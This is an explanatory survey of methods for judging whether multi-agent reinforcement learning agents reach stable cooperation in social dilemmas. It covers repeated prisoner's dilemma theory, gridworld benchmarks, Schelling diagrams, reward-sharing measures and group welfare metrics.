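# Evaluating whether multi-agent learning systems reach cooperative equilibria

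## What does it mean to say that learning agents have reached a cooperative equilibrium?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In many of these environments, the agents face a social dilemma, in which all of them do better if all cooperate, but any one of them can gain by defecting, which means benefiting itself at a cost to the rest. Researchers train agents in such games and often report that the agents learned to cooperate.

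A cooperative equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, under which the group does well and no agent could earn more by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A researcher can tell from the scores whether the group does well, but not whether an agent could have earned more, because that depends on games that nobody played. Most of the difficulty in evaluating claims about cooperation comes from this second condition.

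### Markov games and the agents that learn in them

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. The agent's return is the total reward it collects over one episode (one complete play of the game). Researchers often discount this total by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 is patient, meaning that distant rewards still count towards its return, whereas with γ = 0.1 little beyond the next step or two matters. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected return.

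Several agents acting in one environment can be modeled as a Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent's reward therefore depends on what all of them do. If the reward functions are identical, the agents form a team and none has a motive to defect. If the rewards always sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Social dilemmas lie between these extremes, among the games that Du and colleagues call mixed-motive.

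The simplest way to train agents in such a game is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own algorithm on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Garrido-Merchán states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that an agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem only while the others' policies stay fixed. The guarantees of single-agent algorithms therefore don't hold during training. Even a flat learning curve is weak evidence that the agents have settled, since in some games the curve is flat while their policies keep cycling in response to one another. For this reason, researchers prefer to evaluate frozen policies, with learning and exploration switched off.

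Evaluators must also choose whom the agents play. In self-play, each agent meets the partners it trained with, which may be copies of itself, so the score depends on both agents. Garrido-Merchán shows this with a small two-player zero-sum game. One pair of policies gives the first player a return of 6.711, although the most this player can guarantee itself against a competent opponent is 4.737. The difference comes from the opponent's mistakes. In a social dilemma, a high self-play score may likewise owe as much to an obliging partner as to the agent.

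### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

The smallest social dilemma has two players, two actions each and no changing state. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most against the other player's fixed policy. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the best response in both cases. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each policy is a best response to the rest, and when this game is played once, only mutual defection qualifies. Mutual cooperation gives the best joint result, but it is not an equilibrium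 because each player could gain 2 by defecting while the other cooperates.

Repetition changes the analysis because a policy can now respond to earlier actions. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. If both players use grim trigger, cooperating throughout yields 3/(1 − γ) to each. A player who defects gets 5 immediately and at most 1 in every later round, because the other player never cooperates again, for a total of at most 5 + γ/(1 − γ). The two totals are equal at γ = 1/2. Defecting yields more at γ = 0.4 (5.67 versus 5), while cooperating yields more at γ = 0.6 (7.5 versus 6.5).

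Tit-for-tat requires more patience because it punishes a defection for only one round. Garrido-Merchán calculates that when γ is below 2/3, a player does better by alternating between defection and cooperation, earning 5, then 0, then 5 again, than by cooperating every round. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) argue in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium at all, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. That seems too strong for a game without mistakes, where both replies earn 3 a round. It is right once a player defects by mistake, because two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, whereas an unconditional cooperator would end the cycle.

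These calculations assume two conditions that are easy to overlook in an experiment. First, the game must have no last round that the players can foresee. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, note that when fully informed players know the game has a fixed, finite number of rounds, the theory predicts defection in every round. Players defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will defect there whatever happens, the threat of punishment can't deter defection in the round before it either, and so on back to the start. Second, the policy must have some memory. An agent that cannot tell whether its partner just defected cannot make its own cooperation depend on what its partner did, so a network whose only input is the current state of the prisoner's dilemma can be in equilibrium only by defecting.

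### Many equilibria

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of the many strategies that can form equilibria in a repeated game. Under the folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 for players who discount the future, almost any division of payoffs that the game can produce is the result of some equilibrium if the players are patient enough and can see what the others did. Each player must also get more than it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The theorem has technical conditions, such as a shared source of randomness, but they matter little here.

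In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who always defects can hold a player down to an average payoff of 1 a round. Every feasible pair of averages above 1 is therefore a possible equilibrium outcome. These pairs include 3 each, but also a lopsided split in which one player averages 4.3 and the other accepts 1.01 because the alternative is permanent punishment. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the statement "the agents reached an equilibrium" of this game "conveys almost nothing". Speaking of *the* cooperative equilibrium is misleading for the same reason, since there are usually many, with different total payoffs and different divisions between the players.

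The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium will arise. Fatima and colleagues consider this a basic limit of classical game theory, which does not explain how players would come to expect the same equilibrium or how play would move from one to another. For learning agents, the equilibrium reached depends on the combination of algorithm, memory and discount factor. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that giving agents memory adds cooperative equilibria without removing the uncooperative ones, and that self-play can drift more readily to permanent defection.

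### Two pairs with the same record

Suppose two pairs of agents each play a thousand rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, and we record every action and payoff. The agents in one pair cooperate in every round whatever happens, while those in the other play grim trigger.

The two records are identical. Every agent cooperates and earns 3 in every round. Welfare, a single number for how well the group did, is the same for both pairs under any formula computed from the returns. The cooperation rate, the share of actions that count as cooperative, is 100 per cent for both.

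If a newcomer that maximizes only its own return replaces one agent in each pair, it earns 30 in either pair by continuing to cooperate. Against an unconditional cooperator, it can earn 50 by always defecting, so the original pair was far from equilibrium. Against a grim-trigger player, defecting earns it at most 14, so cooperation is its best response. Lerer and Peysakhovich use the grim-trigger pair to make the same point about Markov games, where policies can earn the payoffs of full cooperation by threatening to defect in situations that never arise in actual play.

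A researcher can tell the pairs apart only by intervening, either by making one agent defect or by replacing it with a different agent. A million more rounds would add the same lines to both records, because the policies differ only in how they would respond to a defection, and no agent defects. Even the grim-trigger pair is in equilibrium only if the players are patient enough. At γ = 0.4, the same two policies would still produce a record of constant cooperation, but either player would gain by defecting.

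### From matrices to gridworlds

In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" is the name of an action. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected that real cooperation takes time, comes in degrees and has to be learned as a skill, so the word describes a policy rather than a single action. They instead studied social dilemmas in Markov games played on a grid. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. An agent hit twice is removed for a while, leaving the apples to its rival. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught.

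Nobody can write down a payoff table for such games in advance, so Leibo and colleagues estimated one. They trained some agents where apples were plentiful, which made them peaceful, and others where apples were scarce, which made them aggressive. They then sampled agents of both kinds, had them play against each other, and recorded the average returns in a two-by-two table. Both Gathering and Wolfpack produced tables with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

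Larger neural networks nevertheless led to more defection in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming the beam, and to less in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together. More patient agents, meaning those with a higher discount factor, defected more readily in both games, although patience is what makes cooperation sustainable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because knocking out a rival brings a benefit only later, so an impatient agent has little reason to do it. A payoff table would not show these effects of network size and patience.

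Moving from matrix games to gridworlds made the experiments richer but the claims harder to check. Checking that both players are best responding takes two comparisons in a two-by-two matrix game, but in a gridworld it requires searching through too many policies to list. Researchers also have to define what counts as defecting. Much of the research since then has used three environments.

The Coin Game has two players, each with its own colour, on a five-by-five board where coins of both colours appear from time to time. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking the other player's coin therefore raises a player's own score by 1 but lowers the total by 1, so the total is highest when each player takes only its own colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents on games that ended at random, after 500 steps on average,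 whereas *D3C* (2020) describes episodes of exactly 500 steps. Some versions also change the payoffs. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a player 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for any other. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Clean Up is a public goods problem. In the version used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), five agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in a field. Waste builds up in an aquifer elsewhere on the map, which slows the apples' regrowth and, above a certain level, stops it. Each episode starts just past that level, so at least one agent has to leave the field and clean the aquifer before any apples can grow. Cleaning earns no reward. An agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all do this,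 none of them earns anything.

Commons Harvest reverses the problem, because agents cooperate by holding back. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, and apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. If agents pick every apple in a patch, nothing grows back there until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps in most accounts. Each agent benefits from picking quickly, but the group does better when everyone shows restraint. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) let agents fire a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps. Hughes and colleagues, who call the game simply Harvest, replaced this with a beam that reduces the target's reward. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, ordinary self-interested learners failed to reach good outcomes in either Harvest or Clean Up.

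### Four claims and the tests they need

A report that agents "learned to cooperate" in one of these environments may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it takes to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The group did well | The returns of all agents, combined into a measure of welfare |
| Behaviour | The agents acted cooperatively | A record of actions and a stated rule for which of them count as cooperative |
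| Stability | No agent would gain by deviating | A search for one agent's best response while the others' policies stay fixed |
| Transfer | The behaviour carries over to other partners | Games with partners from separate training runs, or of other kinds |

Learning agents can reach a good outcome without behaving cooperatively, as the training runs of Perolat and colleagues show. At the start, their agents wandered at random through Commons Harvest. The apples stayed plentiful and the group's total was close to the highest it would ever reach, though no agent was exercising restraint. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents learned to harvest efficiently. Then they began to strip the map, and the total fell to less than half of what random wandering had produced. From about episode 1,500 it climbed again and ended slightly above its original level. It recovered because the agents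 had learned to shoot each other. Every hit took an agent out of the game, so fewer agents were picking at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. A reader who saw only the group's total could conclude that the agents had learned to share, although by the researchers' own measure of peace their behaviour had been getting steadily worse.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared the stability of two kinds of learning agents that resemble the two pairs in the prisoner's dilemma. They trained one set of Coin Game agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which produced unconditional cooperators. They also built an agent modeled on tit-for-tat. It estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and when the total passes a threshold, it defects for long enough to make the departures a net loss, then resumes cooperating. When paired with their own kind, the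 cooperators had a slightly better outcome, averaging 68 points each compared with 63 for the tit-for-tat agents. But defecting instead of cooperating earned a partner 41 points more against an unconditional cooperator and 33 points less against a tit-for-tat agent.

That comparison covers only two of the ways a partner might behave, while a claim of stability covers all of them. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also froze each agent and trained a fresh, selfish learner against it. The learner came to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent. This is better evidence, though a learner may miss a profitable deviation that exists.

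Stability in this sense is a property of fixed policies, and it doesn't follow from training having settled down. *D3C*, in which agents adjust how much weight they give to each other's rewards, reports average returns close to the best possible in the Coin Game. In a single run, however, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to defecting and then cooperated again, and such swings appeared under various settings. The result of a test on frozen policies would therefore have depended on when in training they were frozen.

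Transfer does not follow from the other three claims. Grim trigger is an equilibrium policy in theory, but when Lerer and Peysakhovich built a version of it for the Coin Game, two such agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two defectors. Each agent treated any departure from the exact move it expected as a defection, even though a gridworld has many equally cooperative paths to a coin. Two agents from the same training run may share habits that prevent such misunderstandings, but an unfamiliar partner will not share them. Unfamiliar partners can also be hostile. Du and colleagues require an agent to reciprocate with unfamiliar partners who cooperate and to resist those who try to exploit it, and games between agents trained together test neither ability.

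## Is the test environment a social dilemma?

A report of cooperation means little if the agents had no reason to defect. If the cooperative policy also earns each agent the most reward, selfish learners should find it without any special method. If they still do badly, the cause is the learning algorithm, not a conflict of interest. Researchers can rarely tell from a gridworld's rules whether it is a social dilemma, so they run cooperative and defecting policies in it and compare the rewards.

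### Conditions for two players and for many

In a two-player game with two actions, each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S and the players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed or fear. Greed (T > R) means a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear (P > S) means a player gains by defecting against a defector. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) also requires that 2R > T + S, which rules out games where the pair would do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

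A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more players. Seven agents with two policies each can form 128 combinations. Hughes and colleagues avoid this by counting cooperators instead of listing who they are. Let C(k) be the average return of an agent that cooperates while k of the other agents cooperate, and D(k) the average return of an agent that defects in the same company. In this notation, which differs slightly from theirs, a game with N players is a social dilemma under these conditions:

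- Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: C(N − 1) > D(0).
- Mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator among defectors: C(N − 1) > C(0).
- Fear, greed or both are present. Fear means that D(k) > C(k) when few others cooperate, and greed means that D(k) > C(k) when many do.

Three classic two-player games satisfy these conditions in different ways. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs are the ones used earlier, and the payoffs in the other two rows are illustrative.

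| Game | C(0) | D(0) | C(1) | D(1) | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Fear and greed |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Fear |

Definitions of a social dilemma vary, and an environment can meet one but not another. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, require that the total return rise whenever an agent switches to cooperation, whatever the others are doing. The Stag Hunt above fails this test because a lone cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 3. Averaging across agents is also a problem when they are not interchangeable. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which deals with unequal payoffs, states the conditions separately for each agent, so mutual cooperation must be better for every agent, not just on average.

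### Reading a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C(k) and D(k) as two curves, with the number of other cooperators on the horizontal axis. If the defection curve is higher at the left end, the environment has fear. If it is higher at the right end, the environment has greed.

The curves also show the equilibria of the game in which each agent chooses one of the two policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defection curve is higher everywhere, so only mutual defection is an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the curves cross. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a lone cooperator gets nothing, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because neither player gains by defecting. In Chicken, one player cooperates and the other defects at equilibrium.

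A claim of cooperation means something different depending on whether the game involves fear, greed, or both. Agents that cooperate in a game with fear but no greed have solved a problem of trust, since each would defect only if it expected the others to. They have not resisted a temptation to free-ride, because an agent gains nothing by defecting when the others cooperate.

### The check in SocialJax

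In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew Schelling diagrams for nine environments, most of them adapted from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an earlier suite of multi-agent games. They treated agents trained on common reward, which learned to raise the group's total, as cooperators, and agents trained on individual reward as defectors. They then mixed the two sets in every proportion, from all defectors to all cooperators, and averaged each set's returns over 30 episodes.

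All nine environments qualified as social dilemmas. Six showed fear: the Coin Game, three versions of Commons Harvest, Mushrooms and Gift Refinement, in which tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away. In these six, an agent did better to defect if some of the others defected but to cooperate if all of them cooperated. The other three, Clean Up, Coop Mining and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, mainly showed greed. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1 or join others to mine gold for 8 each. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then meet to compare them.

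The shapes of the curves reflect the layout of the maps. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a single defector was enough to ruin the others, because it took the last apple in each patch. In a version that divides the apples between two rooms, more than one defector was needed, because a lone defector that had stripped one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

In Clean Up, which has seven agents, no apples grew unless at least three of them cooperated by cleaning the river, because one or two cleaners cannot keep up with the pollution. If at most one other agent cleans, an agent earns almost nothing whether or not it cleans. If two others clean, apples grow only if it cleans too. If three or more others clean, it can spend its time picking apples instead, which is why the environment shows greed.

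Willis and colleagues diagnosed some of these games differently. In their diagram for Commons Harvest, defecting gave a higher return than cooperating however many of the other agents cooperated, so their version had greed as well as fear. In their version of Clean Up, total return jumped at two cooperators rather than three, and defectors also cleaned the river, but later than cooperators did. The two teams used different implementations and training schemes, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

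The Coin Game is a clearer case. *Melting Pot 2.0* treats defection there as the best response to both pure cooperation and pure defection, as in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas Guo and colleagues found that an agent earns more by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting. The rules support the first view, since an agent earns as much from the other player's coins as from its own. Against a partner that does not react, an agent that follows the cooperative policy but also picks up any coin of the other colour in its path must earn more than a pure cooperator. The defectors in Guo and colleagues' experiment evidently used a less rewarding strategy, probably because they had trained only with other selfish agents and had never learned to take advantage of a cooperator.

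### When the learner creates the dilemma

A Schelling diagram compares two sets of policies produced by a learning algorithm, so a weak algorithm can make a game look like a social dilemma when it isn't one. Willis and colleagues found this when they examined Externality Mushrooms, the *Melting Pot* game on which the Mushrooms environment is based.

In this game, five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, divided among the other four. These rewards alone seem to create a dilemma between eating red for oneself and eating green or blue for the group.

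Willis and colleagues trained selfish agents in two ways, both using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Agents that started in the full five-player game ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and earned low returns. Others went through a curriculum that began with a single agent and gradually added players. These agents ate more of the mushrooms that benefit the group, although they too were maximizing only their own rewards.

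The researchers then mixed agents trained with the curriculum, as cooperators, with agents trained without it, as defectors. Agents generally earned more by following the cooperative policy. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats a green one causes its neighbours to eat more green ones later and gets a share of the reward each time. This makes green the better choice even for a selfish agent. PPO did not learn this without the curriculum because the benefit arrives many steps later and through the actions of others. The total return was also highest when one agent defected, which violates the researchers' requirement that every switch to cooperation raise the total. They concluded that the game is not a social dilemma.

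Poor returns among selfish agents thus don't prove that self-interest caused them. The opposite error is also possible, because the diagram won't show greed if the defecting policy is bad at exploiting cooperators. This probably happened in the Coin Game. In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up, agents trained on individual reward ended with an average return of 0, so they had little practice picking apples. A more skilful free-rider might gain more than their diagram shows.

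Two other ways of producing the policies depend less on training, but each has a drawback. Hughes and colleagues used one of them, restricting what some agents could do. In Harvest, they made agents cooperate by preventing them from gathering apples where few remained. In Clean Up, they made agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean. These restrictions make clear what counts as cooperating, but the comparison covers only the form of defection the researchers had in mind.

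*OpenSocialJax* (2026) checks for a social dilemma without training any agents. A language model plays every agent, with instructions that differ only in the description of the agent's role. Cooperators are told to care about the whole group, and defectors to pursue their own interest. The environment rewards each agent individually, agents do not know each other's roles, and a defector is free to clean if it judges that cleaning will increase its own reward. Both environments tested met the conditions for a dilemma, but this result depends on how well the model works out which actions serve a defector's own interest.

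### What a comparison of fixed policies leaves out

Empirical game-theoretic analysis restricts a complicated game to a few fixed policies, estimates their payoffs by simulation and analyses the small game that results. This makes gridworlds tractable. With two policies and seven interchangeable agents, a researcher needs to simulate only eight group compositions. However, the conclusions apply to the small game and may not hold for the original one.

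Limiting which policies players can choose can remove cooperative equilibria from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the discount factor is γ = 0.9 and the only policies are always cooperate and always defect. The choice between them is itself a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection. Adding grim trigger makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium without changing the underlying game's rules or payoffs, because at this discount factor defecting against a grim-trigger player earns less than cooperating with it.

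Stable cooperation is possible even when a Schelling diagram shows that defecting always yields a higher reward than cooperating. The diagram shows that the defecting policies used to draw it can exploit the cooperative ones, but another cooperative policy might punish defection and so remove the gain. Agents trained on a common reward have no incentive to learn such punishment, because it usually lowers the total reward.

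If a defector earns more than a cooperator alongside the same co-players, then a profitable deviation exists, barring sampling error. A defector that earns less does not rule one out, because a better defector may exist. A diagram that shows fear but no greed therefore leaves open whether mutual cooperation is stable in the full game.

### How strong is the dilemma?

The conditions establish whether an environment is a social dilemma, but dilemmas differ in how hard they are to overcome. One measure of this difficulty is how much the players would have to care about the group before cooperation became stable.

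Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer introduced the selfishness level, which is measured by adding α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The level is the smallest α at which some equilibrium of the altered game gives the highest possible total in the original one. With S set to zero, Roesch and colleagues show that the level of a two-player dilemma is (T − R)/(2R − T) if T > R, and zero otherwise. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this gives (5 − 3)/(6 − 5) = 2. At α = 2, a player values mutual cooperation at 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 and defecting against a cooperator at 5 + 2 × 5 = 15, so it no longer gains by defecting.

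The selfishness level reflects only greed. It is zero for a Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, no matter how likely the players are to end up in the other equilibrium. Roesch and colleagues extend the measure to two-player Markov games by calculating it for each critical state, where the players face a dilemma, and taking the maximum. A single state that allows gross exploitation can therefore determine the whole game's score. For their experiments on Clean Up and Harvest, the level was too complex to calculate, so they set α by hand and found that a value of 100 noticeably improved the group's results.

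The self-interest level defined by Willis and colleagues is easier to estimate by training. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, s ranges from 1/n, where all agents receive the same amount (common reward), to 1, where each keeps everything it earns (individual reward). The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate, so a low level means a strong dilemma.

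In the same prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 5s by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so cooperation is better when s is below 0.6. Against a defector, it gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is better when s is below 0.8. The level is the lower of these two thresholds, 0.6. At that level, each player values a point for the other at two-thirds of a point for itself, the same ratio implied by a selfishness level of 2.

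For Markov games, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training selfish agents through the curriculum described above, then lowering s step by step and continuing training at each value. The estimate is the largest s at which the total return is not statistically worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish policies makes the test demanding. If even these agents become cooperative, the researchers argue, learning can probably no longer get stuck in the uncooperative outcome.

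They applied this to three *Melting Pot* environments with five seeds each:

- In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents maintained good returns, but groups of five to seven stripped the map. With seven agents, the average total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. The self-interest level is therefore at least 0.29 and below 0.33, which means that an agent has to value another's apple at about two-fifths of its own.
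- In Clean Up, the level is at least 0.25 and below 0.29, so an agent has to value another's apple at about half of its own. After training with reward exchange, one agent in a recorded run had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and lived on its share of the others' rewards.
- In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not raise the total at all, which is further evidence that the game is not a dilemma.

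The estimates depend on where training starts. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, groups also learned to cooperate at a value of s slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. The level is therefore best understood as the amount of sharing that lets agents move from a selfish outcome to cooperation. Less sharing may be enough to keep them from reaching a selfish outcome in the first place.

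### Common reward is not the ceiling

Guo and colleagues also trained agents with reward exchange in all nine of their environments. They express the amount of sharing as a ratio, the value of another agent's reward relative to one's own, which runs from 0 for individual reward to 1 for common reward. The table gives the average returns and, in the last column, the smallest ratio at which agents achieved at least 95 per cent of the best result.

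| Environment | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common | Sharing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
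| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |

The most striking result is in Clean Up, where agents that valued others' rewards half as much as their own averaged 1,780 ± 340, compared with 970 ± 90 for agents on common reward. Common reward removes every conflict of interest, but it also makes learning harder. Each agent's reward depends on what all seven did, so it cannot easily tell which of its own actions helped, and an idle agent is rewarded for its teammates' work. Keeping some individual reward makes the signal clearer.

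Researchers often use agents trained on common reward as a benchmark for full cooperation, and Willis and colleagues define maximal cooperation this way. By this benchmark, agents with partial reward sharing in Clean Up would be 184 per cent cooperative. Willis and colleagues also provide evidence against treating the benchmark as a ceiling. In their Commons Harvest, seven agents on common reward collected less in total than a single agent did alone on the map. All seven would have been better off if six had stayed idle and shared the seventh's harvest.

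The same shortfall affects the Schelling diagrams, since their cooperators come from common-reward training. In Clean Up, that training scheme had reached little more than half of the best known return, so better cooperators could change the height of the curve.

The table and the self-interest levels agree on Clean Up, where agents need to value others' rewards at about half of their own. They differ on Harvest, where about two-fifths was enough in Willis and colleagues' experiment but Guo and colleagues' open version needed common reward. In Mushrooms, sharing raised the average return from 232 to 415 in Guo and colleagues' experiment but had no benefit in Willis and colleagues'. This may be because Guo and colleagues didn't use a curriculum, since agents that have not discovered the selfish value of green mushrooms have more to gain from a reward that leads them to those mushrooms. The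 rules for how mushrooms grow back also differ, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### The Coin Game and memory

An environment can be a social dilemma without testing whether agents can reciprocate, which is usually why researchers use a game with many steps. To reciprocate, agents must know what their partner did earlier. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, found that agents in the Coin Game can often know this without remembering anything.

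Khan and colleagues studied opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. They found that an agent without memory did about as well in the Coin Game as one with memory, because of how coins reappear. In their version, a new coin of the same colour appears at a random location as soon as an agent picks one up. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, the agents have almost certainly just raced for the same coin, so one of them was taking a coin that belonged to the other. The only other way to reach that position is for all three to start the episode there, which has a probability of 0.12 per cent. An agent can therefore detect the past defection from the current state and respond to it without memory.

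Success in this game is therefore weak evidence that a method can sustain reciprocity over long periods. The exact trace depends on the implementation. In Guo and colleagues' version, coins appear only on empty squares and independently of earlier pickups, so this clue should be absent, though the agents' positions may still reveal something.

Khan and colleagues identified another problem in experiments that pair an experienced agent with a beginner. The experienced agent can reach every coin first, so the beginner never learns, and a researcher may mistake the beginner's passivity for the effect of a clever strategy. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that a beginner can learn at all when it plays against a fully trained, ordinary selfish agent.

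As a replacement, they used the "in the Matrix" games from the *Melting Pot* suite. Agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and can fire a beam at another agent to start an interaction. The payoffs come from a matrix such as that of the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent's probability of cooperating is the share of its coins that are "cooperate" coins. An agent with one "cooperate" coin and three "defect" coins cooperates with a probability of 25 per cent. Agents see only part of the grid and episodes are much longer, so agents can infer less about the past from what they currently see. A suite of such games called STORM is now available in JaxMARL, a widely used software library.

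Later work has only partly adopted these games. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) acknowledged Khan and colleagues' finding but still tested their reciprocating agents on the Coin Game. They named STORM as the suite designed for longer time horizons but lacked the computing power to use it. JaxMARL offers both the Coin Game and STORM. Guo and colleagues also kept the Coin Game when they added Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, which follows the "in the Matrix" design.

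## How is the welfare of the group measured?

When all agents share one reward, as in a team game, that reward also measures how well the group did. In a social dilemma, each agent has its own return, and Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately describe the state of the group. Researchers therefore report several measures, which can rank the same groups differently. The choice between them depends on how much one agent's loss should count against another's gain.

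### The four measures of Perolat and colleagues

Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures for Commons Harvest, and researchers have since reused them in many other gridworlds. In an episode of T steps with N agents, Rᵢ is the undiscounted return of agent i, and tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects a positive reward.

- Utilitarian measure, or efficiency: U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T. This is the group's total reward per step.
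- Equality: E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). This is one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality in economics. It equals 1 if all returns are the same.
- Sustainability: S = Σᵢ tᵢ / N. A higher value means that agents collect their rewards later in the episode.
- Peace: P = N − (steps spent out of the game, added up over all agents) / T. This is the average number of agents in play at each step.

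The word "utilitarian" refers to several quantities. Perolat and colleagues describe their utilitarian measure as an average over players, but their formula divides the group's total reward by the number of steps. Hughes and colleagues use the same formula and also call it the collective return. Du and colleagues define the collective return as the total for the whole episode, and they note that some researchers report the average per agent instead. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which studies agents that spread reputations, calls this average "utility". If four agents collect 40 apples in 1,000 steps, the total is 40, the average per agent is 10 and the total per step is 0.04. All three measures give the same ranking if group size and episode length are fixed. When group size varies, the rankings can differ. For example, five agents that collect 44 apples have a higher total than four agents that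 collect 40, but a lower average per agent (8.8 versus 10).

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that collect apples at a steady rate score about 500, while agents that strip the map of apples in the first 200 steps score about 100. The score can't show how evenly rewards are spread over time, although *Fairness over Equality* describes it that way. Agents that collect everything around step 500 score the same as agents that collect steadily, and agents that do nothing until the last 100 steps score about 950. The score also doesn't measure how much agents collect, so it is informative only alongside the total.

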